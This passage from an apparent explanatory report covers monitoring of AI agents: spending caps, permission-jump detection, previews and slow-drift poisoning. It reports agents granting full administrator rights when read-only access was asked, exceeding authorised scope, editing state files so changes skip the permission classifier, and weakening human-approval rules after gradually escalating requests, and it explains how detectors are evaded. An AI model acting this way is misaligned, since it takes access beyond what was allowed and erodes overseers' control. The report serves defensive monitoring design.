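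A Google cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, billing administrators and project owners receive emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, after which Google pauses new use of the service. Google estimates spending from list prices instead of waiting for the final bill. Calls already in progress finish, and the customer pays for anything spent before the pause takes effect. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says that caps on AI services trigger within minutes. At the ledger agent's rate of more than $800 a minute, a five-minute delay would still cost over $4,000.

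The cap covers model calls and two services that run code on demand, but not rented machines, which keep running and incurring charges. It would not have stopped the DN42 agent's servers.

More seriously, if an administrator lifts the cap by hand to restore a service, it won't trigger again that month unless someone also raises the amount. An administrator in a hurry on the tenth could therefore leave the service without a cap for three weeks. The documentation also says that Google lifts every cap automatically at the start of the next month, but Nambi's announcement says that a block stays until someone removes it. With an automatic lift, an agent stuck in a loop could start spending again on the first, before anyone has fixed it.

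When a project hits its spending limit, AWS pauses the whole project and stops its resources. The owner has to raise the limit to restart it, so the project never runs without one. If the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS deletes the project's data. AWS intends the feature mainly for experiments and learning, and describes hitting the limit as disruptive.

To make interruptions rarer, AWS does not let customers set a limit below a conservative estimate of their likely spending. The estimate depends partly on the previous month's spending, and if that was high, it becomes the minimum. One month of runaway spending could therefore prevent a customer from setting a strict limit for the next month, when they would most want one.

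AWS also offers optional controls that act several days before a project is expected to reach its limit. They can stop new resources from launching, pause idle ones or shut down the most expensive active ones. Shutting down a model that runs on reserved capacity can delete the weights of a customised version, so the owner would have to retrain it. Operators should check what a provider means by "pause" before relying on it. The controls also depend on forecasts that only work if spending rises over days, but an agent in a loop can use up a monthly budget in minutes.

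### Should a hard cap be the default?

Willison (2026) argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that every service that charges by use should have a hard spending cap unless the customer opts out. Agents make it easy to create software that costs money to run, even for people who have never managed a cloud account. A warning email sent at midnight does not stop the bill from growing by thousands of dollars while the customer is asleep.

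He considers the objection that a business does not want a budget limit to make its website return errors. He expects that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, and that those who disagree can tick a box accepting responsibility for the charges.

Whether he is right depends on what an outage costs. A hobby project loses almost nothing by going offline overnight, but a shop that earns $2,000 an hour would lose $16,000 in eight hours, more than the bill in his example. A cap also gives attackers a new way to take a public service offline. They can push it over its spending limit, for instance by flooding its chatbot with long questions.

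These objections are weaker against a default cap. A business with a valuable service can take the time to read the settings and choose a higher cap, while a beginner probably won't know the choice exists. A cap can also cover only part of the business. For example, PayPal's gateway can block only the group of models whose budget has run out, so a developer can switch to a cheaper model. New caps on the gateway at first only record what they would have blocked, which is a good way to find a limit that is too low.

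### Older limits in payments and trading

Banks faced a similar problem with contactless cards, which let people pay without proving who they are. Article 11 of the EU's Regulation 2018/389 allows this for payments of up to €50. The cardholder must authenticate again, normally by entering a PIN, once the payments since the last authentication total more than €150 or number more than five, depending on which limit the bank chooses to apply. This limits a thief to a few hundred euros at most while requiring only a few seconds of the owner's time to authenticate.

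An agent could use the same scheme, with a counter that resets when a person approves a purchase instead of at midnight. The laboratory might let the agent spend $500 in small orders before it has to ask the manager to review them together. Unreviewed spending would then stay within $500 however long the manager was away, whereas a daily limit would let it grow each day.

Trading firms have long used software that acts faster than people can. On 1 August 2012, the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), technicians had failed to install new code on one of eight servers. A setting meant for the new code activated an old function on that server, which split customers' orders into smaller ones. A counter had once stopped the function when an order was complete, but programmers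 had moved the counter years earlier without retesting the function. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market and made about four million trades.

Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected that limit to any control that could stop trading. Its monitoring system relied on staff to notice the problem on their screens. An internal system sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, partly because the firm had not designed them as alerts.

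The US Market Access Rule, 15c3-5, was already in force. It requires brokers to block orders that would push the total past a preset credit or capital limit, and to reject orders that are too large or appear to be duplicates. The broker must run these checks before an order reaches the market and must have direct and exclusive control over them. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and fined it $12 million. Requiring a limit had not ensured that it worked, so an operator should test a cap by deliberately trying to exceed it, for example by having the buying agent send one $501 order to a dummy supplier.

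The EU's rules for automated trading add a limit on repetition. Article 15 of Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to count how many times a strategy has executed. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. The count does not depend on the amount of money involved, so it can catch a loop like the ledger agent's before the loss is large.

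Requiring a person to restart the system is stricter than what most of the products described above do. Google's caps reset with the calendar. PayPal's gateway has a pause action that ends after a fixed time and occurs only once per budget period, so nobody has to find out what went wrong. A restart by a named person takes more effort, but a timer that resumes a faulty agent only spreads the loss over a longer period. Article 15 also covers orders that the firm still wants to place after a block. Risk managers must check such an order and a designated person must approve it, and the exception applies only to that trade. This avoids the gap in Google's design, where restoring one service can remove its protection for the rest of the month.

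### What an alarm adds below the cap

A cap has to be higher than the most anyone expects to need to spend, or it would keep interrupting legitimate work. The buying agent spends about $160 on an ordinary day and has a daily limit of $2,000. If it began wasting $1,900 a day, it could lose $57,000 in a month without reaching the limit.

Warnings at fixed percentages of the budget cover this gap poorly because they don't account for how fast the agent is spending. An agent with a monthly cap of $1,000 that normally spends $20 a day crosses the 50% mark around the 25th of every month, and its operator learns to ignore the warning email. If the agent spends $300 on the third day, fifteen times the normal amount, the total is only $340 and no warning goes out. An alarm set at ten times normal daily spending would have fired when that day's spending reached $200.

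Google's announcement combines anomaly alerts with spending caps. Its anomaly detector learns a baseline of daily costs for each service and sends an alert when spending departs from it, listing the three billed items that contributed most. Only a cap limits spending until someone reads the alert, and Nambi suggests using the alerts to decide which services need a cap.

An alarm that pauses the agent could hold every order that would take the laboratory's daily spending above $800, five times the normal amount. The agent could then waste at most $800 a day before a person looked, instead of $2,000. The manager could approve the one order that a researcher needs and leave the limit in place for later orders. Because a mistaken pause causes a delay of a few minutes rather than an outage, the laboratory can set the alarm much closer to normal spending than it could set the cap.

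## How can a jump in permissions or reach be recognised?

Letting the laboratory's buying agent add approved suppliers would remove the main defence against paying a fake shop, but a spending limit would not flag the agent's request for this permission because the request involves no spending. To recognise the jump, a monitor has to compare what the agent could do before and after receiving the permission.

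### Why permissions don't fit on one scale

Sets of rights can't always be ranked by size the way amounts of money can. If one set contains the other, the larger one is clearly broader. For example, the right to read and edit all orders contains the right to read them. But the right to read every file in the laboratory and the right to edit this month's orders can't be ranked this way, because each allows something the other doesn't, and the right to read the files is worse for privacy while the right to edit the orders is worse for the budget.

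Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often a task has several smallest sufficient grants of permissions, none of which contains another. Xu grouped related operations into tasks, using tables in which Microsoft and Google publish the operations that each permission allows. The share of such tasks was 30% to 33% on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace data, but only 3.2% for Google. Xu built the tasks from the tables, not from agents' real work, so an operator might see quite different rates.

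One of the Google tasks is reading a project's metadata in BigQuery, a database service. Either of two permissions is sufficient. A BigQuery permission covers 286 operations in 10 services, including some that write data. A read-only permission for Google's cloud covers 565 operations in 27 services. An alarm that counts operations would respond more strongly to the read-only permission, even though only the BigQuery permission would set off an alarm for write access.

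Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't distinguish between them. For example, two permissions that can create new permission grants are both rated 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that software can call) and the other reaches 11. The smaller count may understate the danger, because an agent that can create grants may be able to obtain other rights.

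It helps to count added and removed permissions separately. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) compares two policies by counting the requests that each allows and the other does not. If a change gives the agent 40 new operations and removes none, 40 is a reasonable measure of the jump. If it also removes 300, the total falls, but someone should still review the 40 new ones.

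### First use, excess and rank

The simplest alarm fires when an agent uses a permission for the first time. It needs only a list of past combinations of action and object, such as "edit, supplier record". The action log can also be used to estimate a rough false-alarm rate. The chance that the next action is of a new kind is about the share of past actions whose kind occurred exactly once, according to a standard estimate from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 5 of the last 1,000 actions were the only ones of their kind, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would cause two or three alarms a day. Broader categories reduce the number of alarms, but they can hide a jump. If the log records only "delete", an agent that clears draft orders every morning could erase the invoices without triggering the alarm.

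A second measure is how much more the agent requests than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for this excess. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six tools that can all do the job, three of which carry more privilege than necessary. Six of the eleven models tested used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones in over 30% of scenarios. The weaker tools failed temporarily on the first try, and these failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool 5 times, but switched to one 13 times after trying one weaker tool and 35 times after trying two. These models are no longer the newest, but the pattern suggests taking particular care when checking a call that follows an error. The PocketOS deletion also followed a failed credential.

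Rights can also be ranked roughly by what they let the agent do:

| Rank | Right | Example for the buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | Look up a price |
| 2 | Write | Change the quantity in an order |
| 3 | Delete | Erase old invoices |
| 4 | Grant rights | Approve a new supplier, or give another agent access |

Granting comes last because it can lead to all the others. An alarm could pause the agent whenever an action ranks higher than anything it has done for the same kind of task. The ranks are only ordered labels, so averaging them or computing a z-score would be meaningless. They also don't depend on what the agent is reading or writing, so copying a patient's file is rank 1 even though it could be worse than anything else in the table.

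People agree fairly well on how to rank tools by privilege, though less so near the top. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, labelled ToolPrivBench's tools as read, write or administer and gave each a score from 1 to 10. In a sample of 150 tools, an independent rater chose the same class for 82%. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the researchers had chosen "write" and the rater chose "administer". A clear line between those two classes would matter most for an alarm.

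Showing these labels to the agents mostly delayed their use of strong tools. One Qwen model escalated prematurely in 19% of scenarios, down from 38%, but the share in which it escalated after trying every standard tool rose by 15 percentage points. The labels are probably more useful as input to a check that can stop a call than as advice to the agent.

### Counting objects instead of calls

The number of calls an agent makes is a poor measure of its reach, since one command can delete everything. Wu and colleagues give the example of a command that clears old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can rebuild, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because that project's instructions define "clean" differently. The text of the command is the same in both projects, so the monitor has to check which files it would delete.

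Counting the objects that a command changes directly can also be misleading. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 operations tasks, each with 32 wordings of varying clarity. On tasks that changed one self-contained thing, such as a branch or a build folder, agents exceeded the authorised scope in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the type of work. The rate was 60% for deployment and traffic, and 77% for infrastructure. In those areas an agent may edit a single routing rule or quota that many services depend on, so a useful count would include those services.

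The target's described reach hardly changed how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording described a contained target and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one.

One way to combine number and severity is a weighted count:

reach = sum of the weights of all affected objects

Suppose an idle pod has a weight of 0.01 and a pod running a training job has a weight of 10. A command that kills 2,000 idle pods then has a reach of 20, while one that kills 100 busy pods has a reach of 1,000. The robust log score can compare these values with the reach of the agent's past commands, as it does with dollar amounts. Someone has to choose the weights, but even crude ones distinguish a temporary file from the only copy of a database.

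### Previews

A monitor can count the objects a command will affect only if something predicts or shows those effects before the command runs. Many tools already offer a preview. Git, which tracks versions of code, can list the untracked files that a cleaning command would delete, without deleting them. Most databases can run a deletion inside a transaction, report how many rows it affected, and then wait for a decision to commit or undo it. If the buying agent means to delete 12 draft orders and the database reports 48,000 rows, the agent has probably left out a condition. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, produces a plan that lists what it will create, change and destroy. An operator can save this plan and later apply exactly those changes.

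Previews can be incomplete. Deleting a customer's record may automatically delete rows in other tables that the preview's row count leaves out. A dry run can also go out of date if someone adds files before the real command runs.

Wu's team also measured how much the preview itself contributes to automatic approval. They gave the same checking model either the conversation alone, the conversation plus a model's prediction of the effects, or the conversation plus the effects that their sandbox system, Caper, had observed:

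| What the checking model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With predictions, the checker allowed less harm but still blocked most of the harmless commands. The two lower harm rates amount to 4 and 8 tasks out of 102, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The difference in false blocks is far too large to be chance. In one task, a database update also dropped three tables. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the checker to block the command. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

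Showing the changes afterwards worked less well. With a rival system that gave the agent a summary after each command and left it to undo any damage, 35% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

A local sandbox can't preview everything. Caper has to cut off the network because it couldn't undo an email or a payment. PocketOS's volume was hosted by a cloud provider, so only the provider could have given a useful preview of its deletion. An attacker could also split a harmful change into several commands that each look harmless, and the tests did not include this kind of attack.

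### The request for read-only billing access

Anthropic's billing case, in which Claude answered a request for read-only access with a full administrator role, shows which of these measures would catch a real jump. The role it should have used and the role it chose look the same on most measures:

| Measure | Read-only billing role | Full administrator role |
|---|---|---|
| Calls needed | 1 | 1 |
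| Direct cost | None | None |
| Access records changed | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of the call | Grants rights | Grants rights |
| Highest rank inside the role | Read | Grants rights |
| Rights beyond the request | None | Control of the whole account |

Anthropic does not describe the command, so the single call and single record are assumptions. Ranking the call itself would not reveal the jump, because the correct response would also have been to grant a right. The monitor needs to list what the role allows. The comparison is then easy, since administrative control includes read-only billing access and much more.

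The agent's history might not have revealed the jump, because if the agent set up administrator accounts for new engineers every week, another one would look normal. Anthropic says that auto mode caught the mismatch between the request and the role. That comparison depended on the word "read-only" in the request. If the request had been for "billing access", a checker would have had to guess how much access the person meant.

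### When nobody states the rules

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (Shimeng Yang and colleagues, November 2026) studied three products' permission checkers and found that vague requests caused most of the checkers' errors. Its evidence on misses comes from the AmPermBench benchmark.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for testing Claude Code's auto mode. The requests are to cancel computing jobs, restart services, clean up stored files or delete branches of code. The user's aim is clear, but a request may not specify which objects the agent should touch, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. An answer key defines the permitted targets.

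In that first test, auto mode missed 81% of the out-of-scope actions, partly because 37% of all the actions that changed something never reached the classifier. Auto mode lets agents edit project files freely, and when the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited a state file to get the same result. An alarm on delete commands would also miss these edits, so a measure of reach should track the objects affected, whichever tool the agent uses.

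Shimeng Yang's team recorded the following decisions on the original requests:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Codex's even blocked a slightly smaller share of them.

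The checkers had little information for spotting the 143 out-of-scope actions, because 132 of them broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the output of earlier tools. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership, and the checker approved the deletion of a colleague's files.

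Adding a one-sentence statement of scope to each request cut misses from 67–92% to 8–26%. The sentence named the environment, owner and software component the agent could touch. (The study's abstract gives these figures for the 132 actions, while its results table counts all 143.) When the agents redid the tasks with these sentences, none of the 384 runs produced an out-of-scope action. Stating the scope may therefore help more by guiding the agent than by helping the checker.

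Some errors remained because the checker couldn't identify the target. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, with the owner's name in an earlier search result. In a common test across ten model settings, checkers with explicit rules still missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, but only 4% once they could also read tool outputs. Codex's checker had a different problem, which was that it approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised. In one run it gave 30 actions that rating but considered them only medium-risk, and it approved 16 of them, nearly always citing their small scale or reversibility. The user may not have allowed even a small action, so an alarm should still go off for a breach of scope when the count is low.

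The samples are small. Claude Code's had only 24 actions, so its true miss rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. Two repeat checks of the same actions gave 10 and 16 misses instead of 13. Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the table is not a fair ranking of products. AmPermBench's requests are deliberately vague, and ordinary requests may be clearer. The improvement is probably overstated, because the added sentences came from the answer key, and a busy manager would leave things out.

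I think "miss" is a little harsh on the checkers, since approving an action that nobody has forbidden may not count as a mistake, but the colleague has still lost the files.

### Scope and history together

A monitor therefore needs to compare a request for permissions with a stated scope as well as with the agent's record. The two comparisons can disagree:

| | Inside the stated scope | Outside the stated scope |
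|---|---|---|
| Usual for this agent | Goes ahead | Pauses, since the agent may have been overstepping for months |
| New for this agent | Goes ahead and appears on a weekly list, or pauses if the rank or reach is high | Pauses |

A useful scope specifies the action, the objects, their owner and the environment. The buying agent's scope might be "delete draft orders that this agent created, in the purchasing system only". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds limits on how much data a tool returns to the model and on what the agent may pass to a sub-agent. The laboratory could write such a scope once for each kind of routine work.

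A jump is harder to recognise when the task is new. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes software that derives the permitted calls from the user's instruction and opens a permission dialog for anything else. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that deriving permissions this way can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may expand the request beyond what the user intended. If the scope is unclear, one question before the agent starts is likely to be less disruptive than repeated pauses later.

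In most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own classifier, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for instance, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. When an agent pauses, it should therefore ask for consent to the specific effect, such as "delete 14 branches on the shared server", not to the general goal.

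### Rights that accumulate

An agent can also gain broad permissions through a series of small grants, none of which looks like a jump. In March, the buying agent gets the right to approve small invoices because the manager is busy. In May, it gets the right to add suppliers while the manager is on holiday. Nobody removes either right, so the agent can now add a supplier, order from it and approve its small invoices, which most organisations would never let one employee do. A monitor could catch this by comparing the agent's current rights with those it held on a fixed earlier date, and by checking for dangerous combinations of rights.

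Users of coding agents accumulate permissions in a similar way. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

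Other agents start with too many permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that programs should have the fewest privileges their job requires, and no access by default. According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), coding agents routinely inherit the operator's files, credentials and network access on installation, contrary to this principle. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) proposes treating excess permissions like a software flaw, with a record that stays open until someone narrows the agent's authority, adds a missing control or accepts the risk.

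Expiry dates are the simplest remedy, but a 24-hour right for a ten-minute job lasts almost a day longer than necessary. A right tied to a task ends when the work that justified it is done. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that lets a coding agent edit a second file for part of a task and withdraws the right once the tests pass. The system blocked all ten later attempts to reuse expired rights, while a version without expiry allowed all ten. That difference follows almost directly from the design, so the more informative result is that both versions completed the tasks equally well. However, someone had to specify in advance which extra rights each task might need and when they should end.

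Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used 600 invented office tasks and 15 permissions weighted by risk to estimate the effects of limiting agents' permissions. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Also limiting it to the permissions a classifier predicted for each task raised this to 84.4%, but about 21% of tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. At 50 tasks a day, a person would have to answer about ten requests, more than the six a manager can review in half an hour.

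Noyan also tested a ban on risky combinations of permissions. Without the classifier, the ban removed only 12% to 14% of the exposure in three departments and blocked between 6% and 31% of their legitimate tasks. Broad bans like this probably block too much legitimate work for the exposure they remove, but a laboratory could still forbid one specific combination, such as permission both to add a supplier and to approve its invoices.

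Expiry is easiest to justify for powerful rights that the agent rarely uses. If the buying agent adds one supplier a month, asking each time costs about $5 of the manager's time. The right to read the catalogue doesn't need to expire, since the agent uses it every day and renewing it would only add pauses.

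## What happens when the amounts grow gradually?

Spending, like permissions, can grow through steps that each look normal compared with the last. An alarm that compares a new order with recent orders will often miss this, because the recent orders have grown too. Operators have good reasons to update baselines, but a baseline calculated from recent actions also includes any unwanted ones. Security researchers call this poisoning when someone does it on purpose, but it can also happen without an attacker.

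### Forty-nine orders

Suppose the buying agent estimates demand from its own past orders and adds a 10% safety margin each time. Its usual $40 order grows to $44, then $48.40, and so on. At four orders a day, it passes $4,000 on the 49th increase, after about twelve days.

| Alarm | First order it stops | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| More than twice the average of the last ten orders | None | $46,500 after 49 orders |
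| Fixed limit of $449 | 26th, for $477 | $4,330 |
| CUSUM against the original baseline | 12th, for $126 | $815 |

When each order is 10% larger than the last, the rolling rule never fires, because each order is only 1.63 times the average of the ten before it. Growth would have to exceed about 15% per order to trigger it.

The other two alarms use a median and spread from before the growth began. The $449 limit is the amount at which the log score reaches its threshold of 3.5. The CUSUM is the running total described earlier, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Each order scores 0.138 higher than the last, and the fourth is the first to score above k, so the total starts to rise there. It is 4.3 after the eleventh order and passes 5 at the twelfth.

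Recalculating the robust log score from the last ten orders would not help. Steady growth spreads out the logged amounts as well as raising them, and the score divides one effect by the other. Once all ten orders in the window have grown at the same rate, the next order scores 1.48 whatever that rate is, even if the orders double every time. (A sudden start to such fast growth might trigger the alarm while the window still held older orders.)

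At 1% per order, the frozen CUSUM fires on the 61st order, at $73. The fixed limit takes until the 244th, two months in.

Real orders are much less regular. This agent's normal orders vary by a factor of two, so roughly one in ten would exceed twice the recent average even without growth. The rolling rule would therefore also go off during the growth, but a manager who had seen it go off for ordinary orders every two or three days would have little reason to look more closely. Random variation would also make the CUSUM's alarm come a few orders earlier or later.

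Legitimate growth is a bigger problem, because an agent can't distinguish it from an error by the amounts alone. A laboratory will buy more gloves after hiring three people, but a faulty forecast could also increase its orders.

### Split payments and poisoned detectors

Banks have dealt with a related problem for decades. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers split a larger sum into several deposits to stay below that figure. Congress made such splitting a crime in 1986, even when the money is lawful. Banks must also add up each customer's cash transactions over a business day, which works like the cumulative payment caps described earlier.

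A running total can catch split payments because they stay below a fixed threshold, but gradual growth moves the threshold itself. Innocent activity can resemble either pattern, such as a shop depositing $9,000 in takings every evening.

Network security has a closer parallel in the "boiling frog" attack, in which an attacker adds junk traffic gradually. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector that learns the usual pattern of traffic across a backbone network and flags departures from it. The detector missed 4% of attacks when trained on clean data. It missed 24% when an attacker had added enough junk traffic during the training week to raise the average volume on the affected links by 10%. When the attacker raised the volume by only 5% a week, an attack after three weeks had a 50% chance of going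 undetected.

A year later, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues developed a defence for this detector in *Antidote* (2009). It uses a statistical method that is less sensitive to extreme values, much as a median is less sensitive to outliers than a mean. This helps while the bad data are a minority, but the buying agent's growing orders fill the whole ten-order window within three days.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that detectors that keep retraining on new data, used in industrial control systems, are harder to poison than some others.

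### How far can a baseline move?

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out limits for a simple detector. It keeps the average of past data and flags any new point that lies further from this average than a fixed radius. They assumed the worst case, in which every unwanted point pulls the average as far as it can without raising an alarm. After i unwanted points, with a baseline of n points, the shift in radii is

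- i / n, if the baseline keeps only a fixed number of points
- at most ln(1 + i/n), if it keeps every point it has ever received

For a baseline that starts with 60 orders, this gives:

| Shift of the average | Unwanted orders needed, window of 60 | Unwanted orders needed, all history kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 60 | 103 |
| 2 radii | 120 | 383 |
| 3 radii | 180 | 1,145 |

On the buying agent's log scale, one radius is a factor of about eleven, so a shift of one radius would raise the alarm limit from $449 to about $5,000. Keeping all history makes large shifts much harder to produce, but it also makes the baseline slow to follow legitimate changes, which is why it was being updated in the first place.

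A second, more encouraging result is that if unwanted points make up only a share ν of the data and the wanted points stay where they were, the expected shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the poisoning lasts.

| Unwanted share of orders | Largest expected shift | Alarm limit rises from $449 to |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 radii | $510 |
| 20% | 0.25 radii | $820 |
| 50% | 1 radius | $5,000 |

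An agent's own record doesn't offer this protection, since a faulty agent may produce nothing but faulty orders. A baseline pooled from twenty similar agents would, because one agent could contribute only about 5% of the data. This is a good reason to use the pooled baseline even for an agent with a long history. The protection disappears if all twenty agents run on the same model and an update changes their behaviour together.

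### Drift too slow to trigger an alarm

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, examined how slow growth has to be to escape detection, using four simulated walking robots. Each robot had a model that predicted its next sensor readings, and detectors raised an alarm when the prediction errors looked abnormal. After 300 normal steps, Hong added to the readings a false offset that grew by a fixed amount at every step.

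For all four robots, the detection rate went from almost 0% to almost 100% over a narrow range of drift rates. Changing one detector's settings moved this boundary by about a factor of ten, while using a larger prediction model hardly moved it. A formula that predicted the boundary well for one robot did poorly across all four, so an operator would have to find the boundary for each agent. One way is to replay a log and include slow growth among the planted failures, using copies of real orders that increase by 1%, 5% or 10% each time.

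One robot, the single-legged Hopper, often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At one drift rate it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of evidence. Hopper was fragile, falling in about half the runs even with almost no drift. Still, an agent could run into the same problem if it restarted a slightly larger share of a company's servers each night. The service might fail once half were down at once, before the trend was statistically clear. A fixed limit based on what the service can withstand would be safer there than any comparison with past restarts.

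Hong also reports that no detector noticed drift that swung back and forth, at any intensity, and attributes this to the ups and downs cancelling out. Two problems weaken the evidence that detectors always miss this kind of drift. At the same intensity setting, the steady drift ended up 700 times as large as the peak of the oscillating drift, so the two were not compared at equal size. The paper also reports false-alarm rates of 12% to 44% for one robot with almost no drift, which is hard to reconcile with detection rates near zero. Oscillation is less worrying for purchases, because an order still has to pass the fixed limits when the amount swings up.

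In Hong's tests, the CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift, because the prediction errors wandered even when nothing was wrong. A laboratory whose spending follows grant deadlines could have the same problem, so its operator should replay old logs through the CUSUM before trusting the result of the 49-order example.

### When the requests escalate

With language model agents, the requests can escalate gradually as well as the amounts. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 157 chains of office requests, in which an agent works in a folder of policies, access lists and records. In most chains, the user first requests harmless edits and later asks for a change that would make a file unsafe. In one, the user has the agent explain a software release policy and update a testing threshold, mentions a deadline, and then asks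 it to weaken the requirement for human approval. A judge scores the resulting file rather than what the agent says about it.

Across nine models, the agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, 92.9%. The average was 93.3% for requests that weakened human control over AI systems. The researchers suggest that these requests look like ordinary administration, so models may not recognise the danger.

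It is less clear how much the gradual build-up contributed. Chains with the unsafe request in turns 3 to 10 succeeded more often than those that opened with it, but their requests also differed, and each model attempted each chain only once. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. Planted instructions spread over several turns worked better than a single planted message against five of six agents, and the sixth resisted both.

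None of the amounts in *Boiling the Frog* grow. The unsafe edit is usually a single abrupt change to a rule, made after unrelated harmless work. A monitor that compared the approval setting before and after each edit could catch the change on any turn, because the comparison would not include the earlier conversation. This supports keeping at least one check based only on an action's effect, without the history that made the action seem reasonable.

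### Adding up weak signals

If no single step looks bad enough to stop, a monitor can add up mild suspicion over a whole session. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested this on agents exposed to planted instructions. A detector scored each event from 0 to 1 and would normally raise an alarm at 0.50. Corll spread weak instructions through the session so that each scored below 0.50, then ran a CUSUM over the scores. The allowance was the median score of harmless events, about 0.43.

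The method showed some promise when planted instructions told the agent to copy a code repository to an outsider. The increase in the CUSUM separated these instructions from harmless insertions with an AUROC of 0.708, where 0.5 is guessing. The highest single score in each session gave an AUROC of only 0.417, so accumulating scores appeared to help. But the comparison involved four attacked sessions, from three tasks, and six harmless ones. Two of the harmless sessions had larger increases than two of the attacked ones.

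With a wider range of file and download actions, the score fell to 0.167. The detector gave nearly everything about 0.42, harmful or not, so there was no signal to accumulate. Corll concludes that adding up scores can amplify a weak signal but can't create one. The invented restaurant bills in the expenses case would have defeated this method for the same reason.

In *HoneyRoute*, Jin (2026) compared the level of suspicion with its trend. The system scores how suspicious each message sent to a language model is, and the normal alarm level is 1. Jin used another model to write 14 conversations that built up to a harmful request and 30 harmless ones.

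| Rule | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one message reaches 1 | 14 of 14 | 73% |
| Accumulated suspicion is high | Not reported | 97% |
| Scores rise steadily and end at 1.1 or more | 14 of 14 | 6.7% |

The average score rose from 0.94 to 1.51 in the harmful conversations but stayed just below 1 in the harmless ones. The accumulated total therefore grew in both, but only the harmful conversations had a clear slope in their scores.

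Jin chose the thresholds for the trend rule on the same 44 conversations, so these figures overstate its performance. A later test on 60 new conversations used a rule that combined the trend with a recalibrated limit on single messages. The combined rule caught all 35 harmful conversations and flagged two of the 25 harmless ones. With so few harmless conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 25%. Much of the improvement may come from the new single-message limit. On the calibration data, raising that limit to 1.2, without using the trend, cut false alarms from 65% to 15% and missed no attacks.

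A trend rule has the advantage that the buying agent doesn't need a frozen baseline. The operator can fit a straight line through the logged amounts and pause the agent if the slope is clearly above zero. With this agent's usual variation, 10% growth would put the slope three standard errors above zero after about 18 orders, when an order costs $222. Growth of 1% would take about 81 orders, when an order costs $90. Both estimates assume that the line starts where the growth did, which the operator wouldn't know. The operator also couldn't tell from the slope whether the forecast is faulty or the laboratory is growing.

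### What the remedies cost

A frozen baseline is the most direct remedy, but it becomes less accurate as honest work changes. Standard tables for the CUSUM show how quickly the false alarms increase if the laboratory's typical order rises for good reasons and stays there:

| New typical order | Average orders between alarms | Time at four orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| $40 (no change) | 465 | Almost four months |
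| $48 | 139 | Five weeks |
| $57 | 38 | Ten days |
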